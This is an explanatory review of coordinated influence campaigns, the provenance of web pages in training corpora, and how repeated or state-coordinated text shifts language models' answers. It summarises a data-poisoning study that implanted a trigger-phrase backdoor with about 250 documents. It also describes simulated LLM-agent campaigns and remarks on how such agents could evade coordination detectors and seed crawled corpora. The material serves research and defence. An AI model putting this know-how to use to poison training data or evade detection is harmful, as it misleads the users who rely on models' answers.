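People who support the same party or band agree far more often than they would if everyone chose independently, so a test that assumes independence can wrongly label them coordinated. Axelrod and Paolillo (2025), in *Structure and Context of Retweet Coordination in the 2022 U.S. Midterm Elections*, compared each of 73,097 active Twitter users with the three others whose retweets were most similar. A standard significance test of whether two users agree more than chance predicts would have labelled almost all of them coordinated. The test was unsuitable partly because Axelrod and Paolillo had already selected the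 pairs for their similarity.

They instead looked for a natural gap in the scores and found one between a large cluster of weaker ties and a small cluster of stronger ones. This left 2,275 candidates for coordination. More than half of them were promoting Korean pop groups, mainly the band BTS, for music awards in which fans could vote by posting on Twitter. Many others were doing the same for Taylor Swift. The fans openly asked one another for retweets, so they were coordinating, but not to manipulate the election.

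Axelrod and Paolillo explain that people may behave alike because someone organised them or because they share an enthusiasm, and that the two can be hard to tell apart from the outside. Cinelli and colleagues note that researchers have had only limited success in separating authentic from inauthentic coordination. The most common indicator of inauthenticity is a score for how automated an account seems. Mannocci and colleagues point out that this score misses fake accounts run by people and wrongly flags openly automated accounts. They also warn that governments or others could misuse detection tools to silence minorities.

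The Hamilton 68 dashboard led to a public dispute about this kind of error. The Alliance for Securing Democracy, a project of the German Marshall Fund, launched it in August 2017 to show what some 600 Twitter accounts were promoting. The Alliance described the accounts as linked to Russian influence efforts but did not publish the list. News organisations often reported the results as the work of Russian bots.

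In January 2023 the journalist Matt Taibbi published internal Twitter emails about the dashboard and called it a fraud. The emails showed that Twitter staff had reconstructed the list and found many legitimate right-leaning users on it, with little sign that the accounts as a whole were Russian or automated. The Alliance replied that it had never claimed all the accounts were bots or under Russian control. It said its published description had always included people who repeated Russian themes on their own initiative, knowingly or not, and that it had tried to correct journalists who reported otherwise.

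If the Alliance's description is right, it deliberately included sincere users on the list. They were false positives only for the many readers who took it to be a list of Russian accounts. But a measure that combined an operation's accounts with those of people who agreed with it could not show how active the operation was. A developer who filtered a corpus with such a list would remove sincere opinions, and outsiders could not check for this while the list was secret.

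### What a training corpus retains

A developer applying these methods to a training corpus has much less information. The table compares an archive of forum posts with an ordinary web crawl.

| Signal | Forum archive | Web crawl |
|---|---|---|
| Who posted | Username | Usually only the website |
| When | Exact time | At best, a range between two crawls |
| Who replied to whom | Yes | Only where the page shows it |
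| Shared links | Yes | In the raw page, but often not in the extracted text |
| Wording | Yes | Yes |
| Who liked or followed whom | No | No |
| Logins, devices and payments | No | No |

Forum archives are the most promising place to look for coordinated accounts. Saeed and colleagues started with a list of 944 accounts that Reddit had linked to a Russian campaign, of which 335 had posted. They then used Pushshift, an archive of public Reddit posts, to find users who had replied to those accounts or reposted their titles, which produced a network of about 46,000 accounts and 273,000 ties. A developer could build a similar network before stripping the usernames and times from the text. But the archive alone would not have shown which accounts belonged to the campaign. Saeed and colleagues got that information from Reddit.

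For the rest of the web, a developer could treat each website as an account and look for sites that share rare links or phrases. This might reveal that one firm runs thirty news sites. It would work badly for a site that hosts thousands of independent bloggers, and sites that use the same design template might look coordinated because their footers share standard text.

Crawl dates are too coarse to replace posting times. Vargas and colleagues required most matching posts to appear within one minute of each other, while successive crawls are about a month apart. Comparing crawls might still reveal that a network of sites expanded over a year.

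The largest loss is the ability to tell when two texts have the same author. If two unrelated accounts had a one in a hundred chance of sharing a given rare link, their chance of sharing three such links would be about one in a million, provided each choice was independent. A developer can't accumulate this kind of evidence from unsigned pages. Mannocci and colleagues describe networks that connect similar posts rather than similar accounts, which would work without names. But each connection would show only that two texts are alike, which near-duplicate detection already does.

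### Campaigns run by language-model agents

Coordination has usually required people to write instructions or a script for others to follow. Language-model agents, which choose and carry out actions without step-by-step direction, may not need either. In *Emergent Coordinated Behaviors in Networked LLM Agents*, Orlando, Saeedi and colleagues (2025) placed 50 such agents on a simulated social network. Ten had to promote a political candidate and a hashtag. The other 40 played ordinary users, half of whom shared the campaign's politics and half opposed them.

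In one version, the campaign agents knew only their goal. In another, they also knew who their teammates were. In a third, they reviewed their results every five rounds and proposed tactics, which a separate agent combined into a plan. No human guided their choices in any version.

The agents coordinated more when they knew more about one another. They interacted more with their teammates, wrote more similar posts and more often reshared the same content. Telling them who their teammates were had nearly as much effect as letting them plan together.

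This small simulation does not show that any real campaign works this way. The operators who had ChatGPT write posts against US data centres were people using a model as a writing tool. Elmas and colleagues found only simple tactics in the 2023 war, mainly mass retweeting and copied text, though their method might have missed subtler ones.

The simulated agents produced the patterns that current detectors look for, so those detectors might have found them. But their task was to spread a hashtag, and agents told to avoid detection could vary their wording, links and timing. The agents told only their goal left the weakest traces of coordination. That setup might suit a firm that wanted to influence a training corpus, because its accounts would not need to repost one another for attention. The firm would mainly need a crawler to find its pages. Links between its sites would help the crawler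 but could also expose the firm.

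## What can be known about where a document came from

Suppose the firm spread its hundred invented residents across thirty websites that looked like local news. Even if the wording of the pages showed no sign of coordination, the firm would have had to register the sites, rent servers and publish the pages at particular times. These facts are part of a document's provenance, the record of who produced it, when, and who handled it afterward.

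To find out where a document came from, investigators examine the website, the document itself and the person who wrote it. A training corpus keeps little of the evidence they use, and many honest publishers would fail the same checks.

| Signal | What it can establish | Does a corpus keep it? | Honest publishers it may count against |
|---|---|---|---|
| Registration and hosting | Several sites have one operator or supplier | No, though a developer can look up a stored web address | New outlets, and exiles who hide who owns their site |
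| Page template and icon | The same | Only in the raw page | Poor outlets that use a free template |
| Publishing rate | A program probably posts the articles | Roughly, since crawlers miss many pages | News agencies and aggregators |
| Official attribution | A government body holds a particular actor responsible | No, but a developer can match it by address | People who sincerely agree with a foreign government |
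| Byline | The page names an author | Only if the extraction software leaves it in | Anonymous witnesses and exiles |
| Date | The page existed when a crawler fetched it | The crawl date, usually in a separate field | Small outlets that crawlers reach late |
| Content credential, a digital signature on a file | The file has not changed since the key's owner signed it | No | Outlets without the software, and witnesses whom a signature could expose |
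| Personhood credential, an anonymous proof of being a person | An issuer accepted the holder as a person | No | Refugees, dissidents and people without identity papers |

### Websites

*Portal Kombat* (2024), a report by VIGINUM, the French agency that monitors foreign interference online, describes in detail how the agency traced a group of related sites. It began with one pro-Kremlin site aimed at France, part of what others call the Pravda network. Four sister sites addressed readers of German, Polish, Spanish and English. The operators had registered four of the five on the same day, and all five shared a server address in Russia, page code, design and outgoing links. Their small icon also appeared on 41 more sites, mostly named after Ukrainian towns, whose servers had neighbouring addresses. The agency followed the addresses to 147 older sites, which brought the total to 193.

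These clues differ in strength. Neighbouring IP addresses are weak evidence by themselves, because a large hosting company rents them to many unrelated customers. A matching icon adds little to a matching design if both came with the same template. Five sites on one server with the same outgoing links are harder to explain as coincidence, though one web designer might have built them for five similar clients.

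The five sites published 152,464 articles in 89 days, or about 340 per site per day. The French site's channel on Telegram, a messaging service, posted at every hour of the day and never more than nine times in an hour, which suggests a program with a fixed limit. The sites copied all their articles from Telegram channels, Russian news agencies and local institutions, and a machine translation turned the French foreign minister, Catherine Colonna, into "The Column". These patterns are good evidence of automation, but honest aggregators also copy and automate. VIGINUM found that the network's oldest sites mainly carried local news, such as sport and festivals.

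DFRLab's *Russia’s so-called “Pravda” network expands worldwide* (2025) connects the network's first sites to TigerWeb, a digital agency in Russian-occupied Crimea. Old copies of two of the sites in the Internet Archive, a public library of web pages, carried TigerWeb's logo. A review from one of the two sites also described ordering a Crimean news aggregator. This is good evidence of who built the sites, but someone else may pay for them or decide what they publish.

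An exiled newspaper may hide its owners, rent a server abroad and change its address whenever a government blocks it. A new local paper has a recently registered domain and may use the same free website template as a hundred other sites. A developer who treated these signs as proof of manipulation would remove both papers from the training data.

### Official attribution

Official bodies often can't say who is responsible either. The European Union's diplomatic service, EEAS (2026), counted 540 incidents of foreign information manipulation in 2025. It attributed 29% to Russia and 6% to China. It did not attribute the other 65% to anyone, though they showed signs of coordination with Russian or Chinese networks.

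It also classified about 3,000 of the channels that appeared most often. Official state channels made up 2.5%, outlets under state control 7%, and channels with some other link to a state 4.5%. The remaining 86% were "state-aligned", a label for channels that the service had not traced to a state. The service treats these channels as covert, but a blogger who sincerely admires the Russian government could look much the same from the outside. A developer who removed every state-aligned channel might repeat the mistake of people who read the Hamilton 68 list as a list of Russian accounts.

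Campaigns with different sponsors can also use the same infrastructure. EEAS found one network of fake accounts on X that boosted both Spamouflage and Operation Overload, a Russia-aligned campaign known for fake news videos. EEAS concluded that different customers can hire the same network.

The service warns that its data are a selective sample. It looks only for foreign interference, so it would have no reason to investigate a domestic firm that invented residents in a dispute about a reservoir.

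### Bylines, dates and signatures

The author named in a byline may be invented, as in many of the fake net neutrality comments. A publisher can put any date on a page. The crawl date is harder to fake, but it doesn't show which of two pages came first, because the crawler may reach a newspaper's reprint of a water company's text before the original.

Digital signatures are harder to fake. The Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity (C2PA), an industry group, publishes a standard for attaching signed "content credentials" to files. A camera or editing program computes a hash of the file, a number that almost certainly changes if anyone alters the content. The camera or program then adds statements about the file's history, such as the device, the time and any edits, and signs both with a private key. Anyone can check the signature with the matching public key, and a certificate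 from a trusted organisation links that key to its owner.

Adler, Hitzig and colleagues (2024), in *Personhood credentials*, give the example of Truepic, a smartphone application whose signed photographs can come with evidence that nobody has tampered with them. If a resident used it to photograph dead fish, the signature would show that the image had not changed since the application signed it, but not what killed the fish or whether they had been in the reservoir. The firm could also add valid signatures to its own pages.

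A missing signature is weak evidence of manipulation. Many honest publishers don't use signing software, and a website may strip the signature when somebody uploads a file. A witness to police violence may also have good reason to avoid a signature that could identify their phone.

Even where a signature exists, it is usually lost in a text corpus. The signature covers specific content, so it no longer matches once extraction software has removed the menus and code from a signed page. A developer who wanted to use it would have to check it against the original file and store the result with the text. A paraphrase of the page published elsewhere would not carry the signature.

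### One person or a hundred

None of these signals shows whether a hundred pages have a hundred authors. Douceur proved in *The Sybil Attack* (2002) that on a computer network without an authority to vouch for identities, one party can always pose as many, except under unrealistic conditions.

In the model, participants know one another only through messages. One participant can test whether two others are distinct by setting a task that a single party could not do, such as solving two hard puzzles at once. But the puzzles must be easy enough for the weakest honest computer, so an attacker with ρ times that computer's power can solve ρ puzzles in the same time and pass as ρ participants. If the tests are run one after another, an ordinary laptop can pass as any number of participants, because it can solve each invented participant's puzzle in turn.

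Participants could instead rely on vouching. Suppose a forum accepts a newcomer when *q* existing members vouch for them. Attackers who control *q* accounts can then vouch for as many new ones as they like. Even one attacker with an ordinary computer can exploit members who test newcomers at different times, by presenting a different identity to each group of *q* members. If the forum has *C* honest members, this yields

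*C* / *q*, rounded down,

false identities. With 1,000 honest members and a requirement of ten vouchers, one attacker could create all hundred invented residents.

People can meet in person, which Douceur's model excludes. A clerk who sees a hundred residents in one room can be sure they are a hundred people, and if others trust the clerk's word, the clerk serves as the authority that Douceur says a network needs. Domain registrars are a poor substitute because they will sell one customer as many domain names as the customer can afford.

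Adler and colleagues propose personhood credentials to fill this gap. An issuer, such as a government, checks that an applicant is a real person and gives each person at most one credential. The holder can then prove to a website that they have a credential without revealing which one. The website sees a pseudonym that works only there, so it can limit each person to one account. Neither the issuer nor other websites can connect that account to the holder's activity elsewhere, even if they cooperate.

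The credential shows little more than that the issuer accepted a person. The holder can still sell it, post a script for money or let a language model write everything. Since the limit applies to each issuer separately, someone with credentials from three issuers might open three accounts on a site that accepts them all. *Clear Human Web* (Porcelli, 2026) mentions an earlier system, Idena, that tested its users at the same time. This prevents one of the attacks in Douceur's proof, but puppeteers still rented users' keys.

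A hundred valid credentials would make invented residents much less likely, but the holders could still all have copied one letter.

Honest people may be unable to get a credential. Adler and colleagues report that around 850 million people have no official identity document, and refugees may struggle to obtain or keep a credential. A hostile government could deny credentials to dissidents. Readers might then discount what these people write, or even label it disinformation, because it lacks proof of personhood.

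Adoption is still limited. World, which verifies people by scanning their irises, counts about 18 million users, roughly 0.2% of the world's population. *World Foundation raises $52 million in token sale to scale proof-of-human infrastructure* (Dina, 2026) describes World's plans to extend its system to Zoom, Tinder and Docusign, but developers get most of their training text from other sources.

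Porcelli proposes a version for the open web, based on the digital identity wallets that EU law requires member states to offer. A browser would spend an anonymous token at each participating site, and the site's publisher would hold the same kind of proof. Porcelli states that this is not evidence about a page's content, since a person may vouch for a page that a machine wrote. The sites would also block crawlers unless the publisher chose to admit them, so training corpora could lose some of the pages with the best evidence that a person was responsible for them.

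### From the archive to the model

Because a corpus records little about where its documents came from, auditors usually search it for pages from sites they already know to be deceptive. In its April 2026 audit, DFRLab found that the number of English-language Pravda articles in Common Crawl rose from 37 in November 2024 to about 40,000 a year later. The site provides a sitemap, a list of its pages that makes them easy for crawlers to fetch, and DFRLab thinks the crawler had probably also begun to treat the site as more valuable.

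If all 40,000 pages had been in one monthly crawl of two billion pages, they would have made up 20 in every million. Their share could be much higher on a subject that few other sites cover. DFRLab predicts that the pages will almost certainly skew future models' answers on matters of interest to Russian foreign policy. It could not test this in its audit, because the training data of the model it used, Llama 3.1 405B, ended in December 2023, before most of the Pravda material appeared.

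The researchers tested older material instead. They gave the base model, which had not been fine-tuned for conversation, the opening of a known document and checked whether the model continued with the original wording.

| Material | In Common Crawl | What the model reproduced |
|---|---|---|
| A January 2023 article by the Russian state outlet RT about supposed US biological laboratories in Ukraine | At least 17 captures in 2023 | Almost the whole article, word for word |
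| A press release for a Chinese state broadcaster's documentary about the Iraq War | Readable text on sites linked to public relations firms | Almost the whole release |
| Reliable Russian News, a site from the Doppelgänger operation | Nearly 10,000 pages | Nothing the test could find |

The number of archived pages was a poor guide to what the model had memorised. Meta, which made the model, removes duplicates and scores text for quality before training, so its filters may have discarded Reliable Russian News. The site's text could also have entered the training data without this test detecting it. A model trained on a hundred different wordings of one claim may learn the claim without being able to reproduce any of the wordings.

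The RT result has limits as well. A long, nearly exact continuation is strong evidence that the model trained on the article, but not that the text came from those 17 captures, since other websites may have reposted it. A model that can continue an article from its first sentence also won't necessarily endorse the article's claims when a user asks about them.

### Lists of bad domains

The simplest defence is to list known propaganda sites and remove every page that comes from them. GDI's *Russia benefitting from Data Voids to influence LLMs* (2026) proposes a regularly updated exclusion list as a possible remedy for chatbots that search the web. GDI tested Claude Sonnet 5 and Mistral Large with questions on subjects that had little mainstream coverage. In about 70% of the answers it analysed, the models repeated contested or false claims from Kremlin-directed or Kremlin-aligned sites.

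Operators can set up new web addresses faster than such lists can be updated. Qurium (2024), a foundation that investigates attacks on independent media, describes how Doppelgänger used social media to advertise disposable web addresses that existed mainly to redirect readers to other sites. According to EEAS, Storm-1516, another Russia-aligned campaign, used five networks created in 2025, with 453 websites in total.

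Reposting causes a larger problem, because a copy has the address, owner and crawl date of the site that reposted it. Nothing links the copy to the original publisher unless the text names the source. The Pravda sites consist of copies, so blocking them leaves the same articles on the news agencies' own sites and anywhere else that reprinted them. When researchers searched a corpus for state-media text, only 12% of the matching documents were on known government or news domains, so a list limited to those domains would have missed the rest. Ratings of outlets' reliability have the same weakness when they apply to a site rather than to the text.

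Some of the material also reaches sites that no developer would want to block. DFRLab's *Russia-linked Pravda network cited on Wikipedia, LLMs, and X* counted 1,907 links to the network on 1,672 Wikipedia pages in 44 languages. If extraction software removes the links and footnotes, the sentences they supported look like any others on Wikipedia.

If a developer removed every page that links to a listed site, the filter would discard corrections along with the propaganda, because people also link to false claims to correct them. DFRLab examined 153 Community Notes (short corrections that users attach to posts on X) that cited the network. About 110 of them provided evidence against a claim, and about 70 called something fake or fabricated.

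Lists can also be too broad. In *The Digital Poisoners*, Brandizzi searched 29.1 billion Common Crawl documents for 306 domains associated with the Pravda network and found almost two million matches in 2024 alone. This is far more than DFRLab's count, which covered only the English-language site. But after comparing the matching documents with typical propaganda phrases, Brandizzi classified only about 2.68% of them as hardcore propaganda.

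The figure may be low because the search picked up unrelated news sites with "Pravda" ("truth") in their names. About a third of the matches were in Ukrainian and another third in Slovak. Ukrainska Pravda is one of Ukraine's best-known independent news sites, and Pravda is one of Slovakia's main daily newspapers. If the search included either of them, much of what it found was ordinary journalism. The figure could also be low because the network reposts harmless news as well, or because a comparison with set phrases can miss subtler propaganda.

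Brandizzi also checked Nemotron, a filtered training dataset from the chip company Nvidia. The listed domains supplied 30 documents per million in its high-quality portion and 2 per million in its low-quality portion. Brandizzi takes this as a sign that quality filters have trouble detecting subtle propaganda. That may be right, but honest newspapers on the list would also score well. Someone would have to read a sample of the matches to find out which explanation is correct.

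Outsiders can run these checks only on data that developers release. Matching web addresses in that data takes little computation. Brandizzi's search took 1,482 hours of processor time, about a day and a half on a 40-core machine. Judging what the matching pages said was harder, and Brandizzi left out the English-language documents because analysing them would have needed too much computing power.

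## How repetition in training data changes what a model asserts

A planted page's effect on a model's output depends largely on how often and how consistently its claim appears in the training corpus, and on how much other text addresses the same question. Finding the page in the corpus therefore does not show that it changed the output.

Suppose 100 pages in the training data each name one source for a reservoir's contamination. Forty name an old tannery, and the other 60 name twelve different sources, five pages each. If nothing else on the pages helps predict the answer, a model that matched these frequencies would give the tannery a probability of 0.40 and each of the others 0.05. If a user asked for the most likely source, the model would name the tannery, even though most of the pages name something else.

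This happens because every page that names the tannery adjusts the model's weights in the same direction, while the other pages shift the prediction towards different words. Forty planted pages would have the same effect as forty sincere ones with the same text.

### Scattered and consistent errors

Training a model to match the frequencies in its data already favours consistent claims. Krestnikov (2026) tested whether training also favours correct ones in *Truth as a Compression Artifact in Language Model Training*. Each corpus contained 5,000 maths problems, each appearing once with a correct solution and once with a wrong one. In one version, the errors were random. In another, all the wrong solutions to a given type of problem followed the same false rule.

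Krestnikov measured the correct answer's share of the probability:

share = P(correct) / (P(correct) + sum of P(false) over all possible errors)

The sum covers every wrong solution the error-generating program could have written, an average of 12 per problem in the random version. A model that only reproduced the frequencies in its corpus would score 50%, no matter how many kinds of error there were.

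The usual way to measure a model's preference for truth is to compare the correct answer with a single wrong one, which exaggerates the preference. If a model gives the correct answer a probability of 0.5 and spreads the other 0.5 over twelve errors, the correct answer is more probable than any single error, even though the model is as likely to be wrong as right.

| Parameters (weights) in the model | Correct share against random errors | Correct share against one false rule |
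|---|---|---|
| 3.5 million | 18.6% | 43.5% |
| 12 million | 31.6% | 45.8% |
| 26 million | 44.1% | 46.4% |
| 86 million | 59.0% | 48.8% |

Only the largest of these models favoured correct answers over random errors, and only modestly. The usual method would have suggested a much stronger preference, with the correct answer winning 87.4% of comparisons. The smallest models' low scores partly reflect a flaw in the measure, because such models give some probability to answers that never appeared in training. In a related test, the smallest model scored only 64.1% after training on an error-free corpus.

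No model favoured the correct answers when the false ones followed one consistent rule. The scores are slightly below 50% because the false solutions were a little shorter on average, and shorter strings tend to get more probability. When Krestnikov compared only solutions of equal length, the largest model's score rose from 48.8% to 49.3%. Models with up to 3.08 billion parameters showed the same contrast, scoring about 54 to 57% against random errors and about 50% against a consistent rule.

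The difference also affected what the models wrote. The 86-million-parameter models solved 52.8% of new problems after training with random errors, but only 35.5% after training with a consistent false rule. With random errors, the remaining probability is split among different wrong answers, so the correct answer can still be the most likely one, as the tannery was in the example above.

When the false rule was more common than the correct one, the models followed it. They preferred the false solution in 72% of comparisons when the training data had three false solutions for every two correct ones, and in 90% when it had four for every one.

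Krestnikov originally explained the results by compression, arguing that a model can store a rule compactly but has to memorise random errors one at a time. It should therefore resist errors more strongly the more information they take to describe. Krestnikov has withdrawn that claim. In one experiment, choosing at random between two false rules instead of using one raised the correct answer's success in one-to-one comparisons from 47% to 79%, but its share of the probability barely changed, from 47.9% to 47.8%. The model had divided its false predictions between two answers. Krestnikov also withdrew the claims that models of every size favour correct answers and that training pushes consistent errors ahead of the truth.

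Errors can vary and still escape correction if the model can predict which one will appear. In another experiment, a digit in each problem determined which of several wrong answers the corpus gave. The correct answers' share fell to between 43% and 45%. A campaign that told farmers one story and parents another might benefit similarly, since the rest of the page would help the model predict which story would appear. However, the correct answer was still more likely than the corpus's false answer, and Krestnikov couldn't determine whether the models had moved towards the false answers or only become less confident.

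Models sometimes favour the correct answer even when the error is consistent. When a false rule added a fixed number to the first multiplication and left the rest of the solution correct, the correct answer's share was 55.6%. Krestnikov has no tested explanation for this exception and makes no claims about commercial models. Maths problems also differ greatly from political argument, although a test on Wikipedia text gave a similar result. Models trained on a mixture of original paragraphs and versions with consistent substitutions, such as "Japan" for "France", did not prefer the originals.

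### Replacing an answer the model already knows

Krestnikov's models learned both answers from scratch. When a developer instead continues pretraining an existing model on newer text, that model has already learned many answers, so a campaign would have to displace them.

Churina, Chebrolu and Jaidka (2026), in *Layer of Truth*, tested this on four versions of Qwen2.5, an open model, ranging from 0.5 to 7 billion parameters. They continued training each one on passages about 52 simple facts. Some passages stated the fact, and others stated a plausible falsehood, such as that ice hockey players hit a ball instead of a puck. The passages imitated news reports, forum posts and other kinds of writing, so the models saw each claim in many wordings.

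When 10% of the passages were false, the models gave the false answer 5 to 9% of the time. At 50%, they gave it 27 to 33% of the time, and at 90% or more, over 55% of the time. The paper's abstract also gives the figure of over 55% for the 50% condition, but the detailed results contradict it. Some of the false answers at 10% may be mistakes the models would have made anyway.

About 25 to 35% of the models' answers matched neither the fact nor the falsehood, whatever the mixture, so the models mainly replaced correct answers with false ones rather than simply becoming less certain. The change was often abrupt. A model could keep preferring the correct answer through a long stretch of training and then switch within a few checks, so a developer who tested it early might wrongly conclude that the false passages were harmless.

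With equal numbers of true and false passages, the models still gave the false answer less than half the time, presumably because they had already learned the facts. That protection would be weaker for a new local dispute that a model has learned nothing about.

The experiment was much harsher than an ordinary update because it trained the models only on passages about these 52 facts. Prolonged training on falsehoods also did more general damage, lowering the models' commonsense reasoning scores and eventually reducing their explanations to repetitive fragments. No campaign could supply 10% of a commercial model's training data, though it might supply half of the data about one reservoir.

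### State media in commercial models

The most extensive evidence about real media comes from *State media control influences large language models* (Waight, Yang and colleagues, Nature, May 2026), which reports six linked studies. Five concern China, where the Communist Party's Publicity Department gives newspapers scripts to print. The researchers collected 530,694 newspaper articles that they could trace to such scripts and 198,872 articles from Xuexi Qiangguo, an app that teaches Xi Jinping's political thought. They call this material state-coordinated media.

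The first study searched for its wording in 189 million Chinese-language documents from CulturaX, an open training dataset derived from Common Crawl. About 3.1 million documents, or 1.64%, shared enough wording to suggest copying, roughly 41 times the number of documents from Chinese Wikipedia. Among documents that mentioned political leaders or institutions, the match rate ranged from about 3% to 24%, depending on the keyword. A great deal of repeated political language remained even though the dataset's creators had already removed duplicates.

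Only 12% of the matches were on known government or news domains. Waight and colleagues attribute the pattern largely to official language spreading across the Chinese internet. Some matches may come from bloggers who sincerely agreed with an article and pasted part of it.

The second study tested whether commercial models had learned such text. Waight and colleagues chose 20-word phrases distinctive of state-coordinated media and gave the models the first ten words of each. The models completed between 3% and almost 10% of the phrases nearly word for word, at least as often as they completed phrases typical of other Chinese web text. The models had therefore probably trained on state-coordinated media.

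The third study tested whether the text could change a model's answers by continuing the pretraining of Llama 2, an open model trained on very little Chinese. One version was trained on scripted news, another on unscripted state-controlled news on similar topics, and a third on other Chinese web text. After only 6,400 scripted articles, almost 80% of the model's answers in Chinese about China's politics were more favourable to the government than the original model's. The other two sets of text had a similar but weaker effect.

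Some of the changes were large. When asked whether China was an autocracy, the original model answered that it was, but after training on 64,000 scripted articles, it called China a democratic country. The 80% figure, however, counts how often an answer became more favourable, even slightly. Waight and colleagues also trained the model on the articles at the end of its pretraining, when new text tends to have more influence. They don't know how closely the experiment resembles commercial training.

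The fourth study therefore looked for the same pattern in commercial models by asking the same political questions in Chinese and English. Nine research assistants compared pairs of GPT-3.5's answers without knowing which language each had come from. They judged the answer to the Chinese prompt more favourable 75.3% of the time for questions about China and 52.8% of the time for other questions, which is close to chance. When a model judged the answers instead, the same tendency appeared in GPT-4o and two versions of Claude. The fifth study repeated the comparison with questions that real people had asked chatbots or posted on Chinese question-and-answer sites, with similar results.

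The sixth study extended the comparison to 37 countries, each home to at least 70% of the speakers of its national language. Waight and colleagues asked four models about each country's government in that language and in English. The less free a country's press was, the more the answers in its own language tended to favour its government.

### Other explanations for the pattern

Waight and colleagues acknowledge that none of the studies is decisive by itself. Even without state direction, Chinese speakers may write more warmly about China than English speakers do, and a model trained on both could then answer differently in the two languages. The third study is evidence against this as a complete explanation, because scripted news had more effect than unscripted news about similar events. The international comparison is also evidence against it. If people everywhere praised their own governments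 in their own languages, the difference should also appear in countries with a free press.

Those countries differ in other ways, though. Where the press is less free, governments may delete criticism and people may avoid writing it, so missing pages could matter as much as repeated ones. Companies may also fine-tune their models less thoroughly in some languages. Together, the six studies make it likely that state control of the media affects models, but they don't show how much of the difference comes from repetition.

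The commercial models in these studies are now old, but Waight and colleagues used newer models to repeat the phrase-completion test, the comparison of Chinese and English, and the international comparison. Messing, one of the researchers, reports that newer models complete the phrases at substantially higher rates. This makes it less likely that the exposure was limited to older models, but it is weak evidence of greater political influence, because newer models may memorise more text of every kind.

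A government can have this effect without targeting language models. State-funded outlets want as many readers as possible and can afford to publish without a paywall. FDD's *AI-Amplified Narratives* (2026), from a US advocacy think tank, contrasts state media from Qatar, Russia, Turkey and China, which are free to read, with leading newspapers in democracies, which often charge readers or block AI crawlers. A corpus can therefore contain a large share of state media even if nobody intended it.

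Much of this media is also authentic in the sense that state outlets publish it openly under their own names. A newspaper that prints a government script as its own reporting, however, hides the government's role. A model can learn from both in the same way.

### What 250 documents did

Discussions of planted text often cite a much smaller number, about 250 documents. In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly and colleagues (2025) found that this many could implant a hidden behaviour in models with 600 million to 13 billion parameters. The number hardly depended on model size, although the largest model trained on more than twenty times as much text as the smallest.

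The models learned to produce gibberish after a particular trigger phrase. Each planted document contained ordinary text followed by the trigger and a string of random tokens. The documents did not teach the models any false claim, and the models wrote normally when the trigger was absent. So the result does not show that 250 articles can change what a model says about vaccines or a war.

The trigger was an unusual string, so the models had almost no other text from which to learn a different continuation. Millions of pages discuss vaccines, but there may be hardly any about an obscure reservoir, so a few hundred new ones could plausibly change what a model asserts about it. Souly and colleagues did not test this.

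### The dispute over the Pravda network

In March 2025, NewsGuard, a company that tracks misinformation, reported that ten leading chatbots had repeated false claims from the Pravda network 33% of the time. Sadeghi and Blachez (2025), in *A Well-funded Moscow-based Global ‘News’ Network has Infected Western Artificial Intelligence Tools*, concluded that the network was deliberately flooding search results and web crawlers to influence chatbots. The report's text in the AI Incident Database describes 15 of the false stories the network had spread.

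Alyukov, Makhortykh and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs grooming or data voids?*, found a much lower rate. In April 2025, they put 13 questions to ChatGPT-4o, Copilot, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Grok-2, asking each one four times in Manchester and four times in Bern. Of the 416 answers, 21 (5%) supported a false claim and 34 (8%) linked to the Pravda network.

How often answers linked to the Pravda network depended heavily on the question. Three questions concerned well-known claims, such as whether NATO forces were fighting in Ukraine, and none of the 96 answers to them linked to the network. Five questions came from NewsGuard's report, including one about whether President Zelensky had banned the social network Truth Social, and 14 of the 160 answers to them linked to the network. Another five repeated details that appeared only in Pravda stories, such as the claim that the Pentagon supervised 13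 biological weapons laboratories in Armenia, and 20 of the 160 answers to those linked to the network.

Alyukov and colleagues attribute this to "data voids", subjects on which reliable sources have published little. A chatbot that searches the web for an obscure claim may find only the sites that invented or repeated it. They also criticise NewsGuard for not publishing its full questions or scoring rules, for using obscure prompts meant to evade safety filters, and for counting some answers as repeating a claim when they had flagged it as disinformation.

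These criticisms could explain much of the difference between 33% and 5%, but the two audits also used different chatbots and ran weeks apart. The data-void explanation fits the links better than it fits the false answers. Gemini gave about 14 of the 21 false answers and never linked to the Pravda network. Those answers may have come from other websites, from training data or from the model's own mistakes.

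A data void and a deliberate campaign can also occur together. Lawfare argues that campaigns exploit these voids by spreading a story through fringe outlets until AI systems pick it up. Alyukov and colleagues doubt that the Pravda network targets voids deliberately, since it translates pro-Kremlin material whether or not Western media have covered the subject. But indiscriminate republishing will still fill some voids, and a chatbot could give the same answer whether or not the network targeted them.

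Later audits used other questions. *Are Chatbots Spreading Propaganda?* (Greene and Shapiro, 2026) describes a system that generated 6,000 questions from Kremlin propaganda and ordinary news about Ukraine, and collected nearly 90,000 answers from five models. According to InternetUA's *Дослідження* (2026), the think tank Demos analysed 3,000 answers about claims by the Foundation to Battle Injustice, a Russian organisation under EU sanctions. The table also includes GDI's test.

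| Audit | Subject of the questions | Answers that repeated or supported the claims |
|---|---|---|
| Sadeghi and Blachez | False stories spread by the Pravda network | 33% |
| Alyukov and colleagues | Well-known and obscure Kremlin-linked claims | 5% |
| Greene and Shapiro | Kremlin narratives | Under 10%, and lower still for ordinary questions about Ukraine |
| Demos | Claims by one sanctioned organisation | About 17% |
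| GDI | Contested claims with little mainstream coverage | About 70% |

The audits used different scoring rules, so these percentages are not directly comparable. For example, Demos counted separately another 31% of answers, which used the organisation's claims without naming their source. Still, the high figure from GDI and the low one from Greene and Shapiro are compatible, because chatbots seem to handle well-covered subjects much better than obscure ones, and most users ask about well-covered subjects. *We tested how AI chatbots would handle foreign propaganda* (Huo, 2026) also found that popular chatbots mostly debunked false stories from China, Iran and Russia, although the AI summaries above search results did worse.

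*LLM grooming, measured* (Bergmanis-Korāts, Tampere and Fillies, 2026) examined 18,263 answers from four AI search assistants during Latvia's 2026 election. Of the Russian-language answers, 34.6% cited sources owned or influenced by hostile states, compared with 9.8% in English and 4.0% in Latvian. Data voids do not fully explain these citations, which were most common on well-documented subjects, where a void should matter least. Only 1% were to the Pravda network, and most of the rest were to overt Russian state media and institutions. The answers were generally factual, so citing a state outlet did not usually mean repeating a falsehood.

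These audits mainly test what chatbots find when they search the web. Neither they nor DFRLab's audit establishes whether the Pravda network has changed any model's weights. The evidence of influence through training is stronger for openly published state media than for this covert network.

### What campaigns share with sincere doctrines

Waight and colleagues expect an institution to influence models most if it produces a large amount of text on a subject, expresses its main ideas consistently, and uses a language that is rare in training data and spoken mainly in one country. They tested this on public health authorities' vaccination schedules, a subject unrelated to propaganda, and found signs of the same influence.

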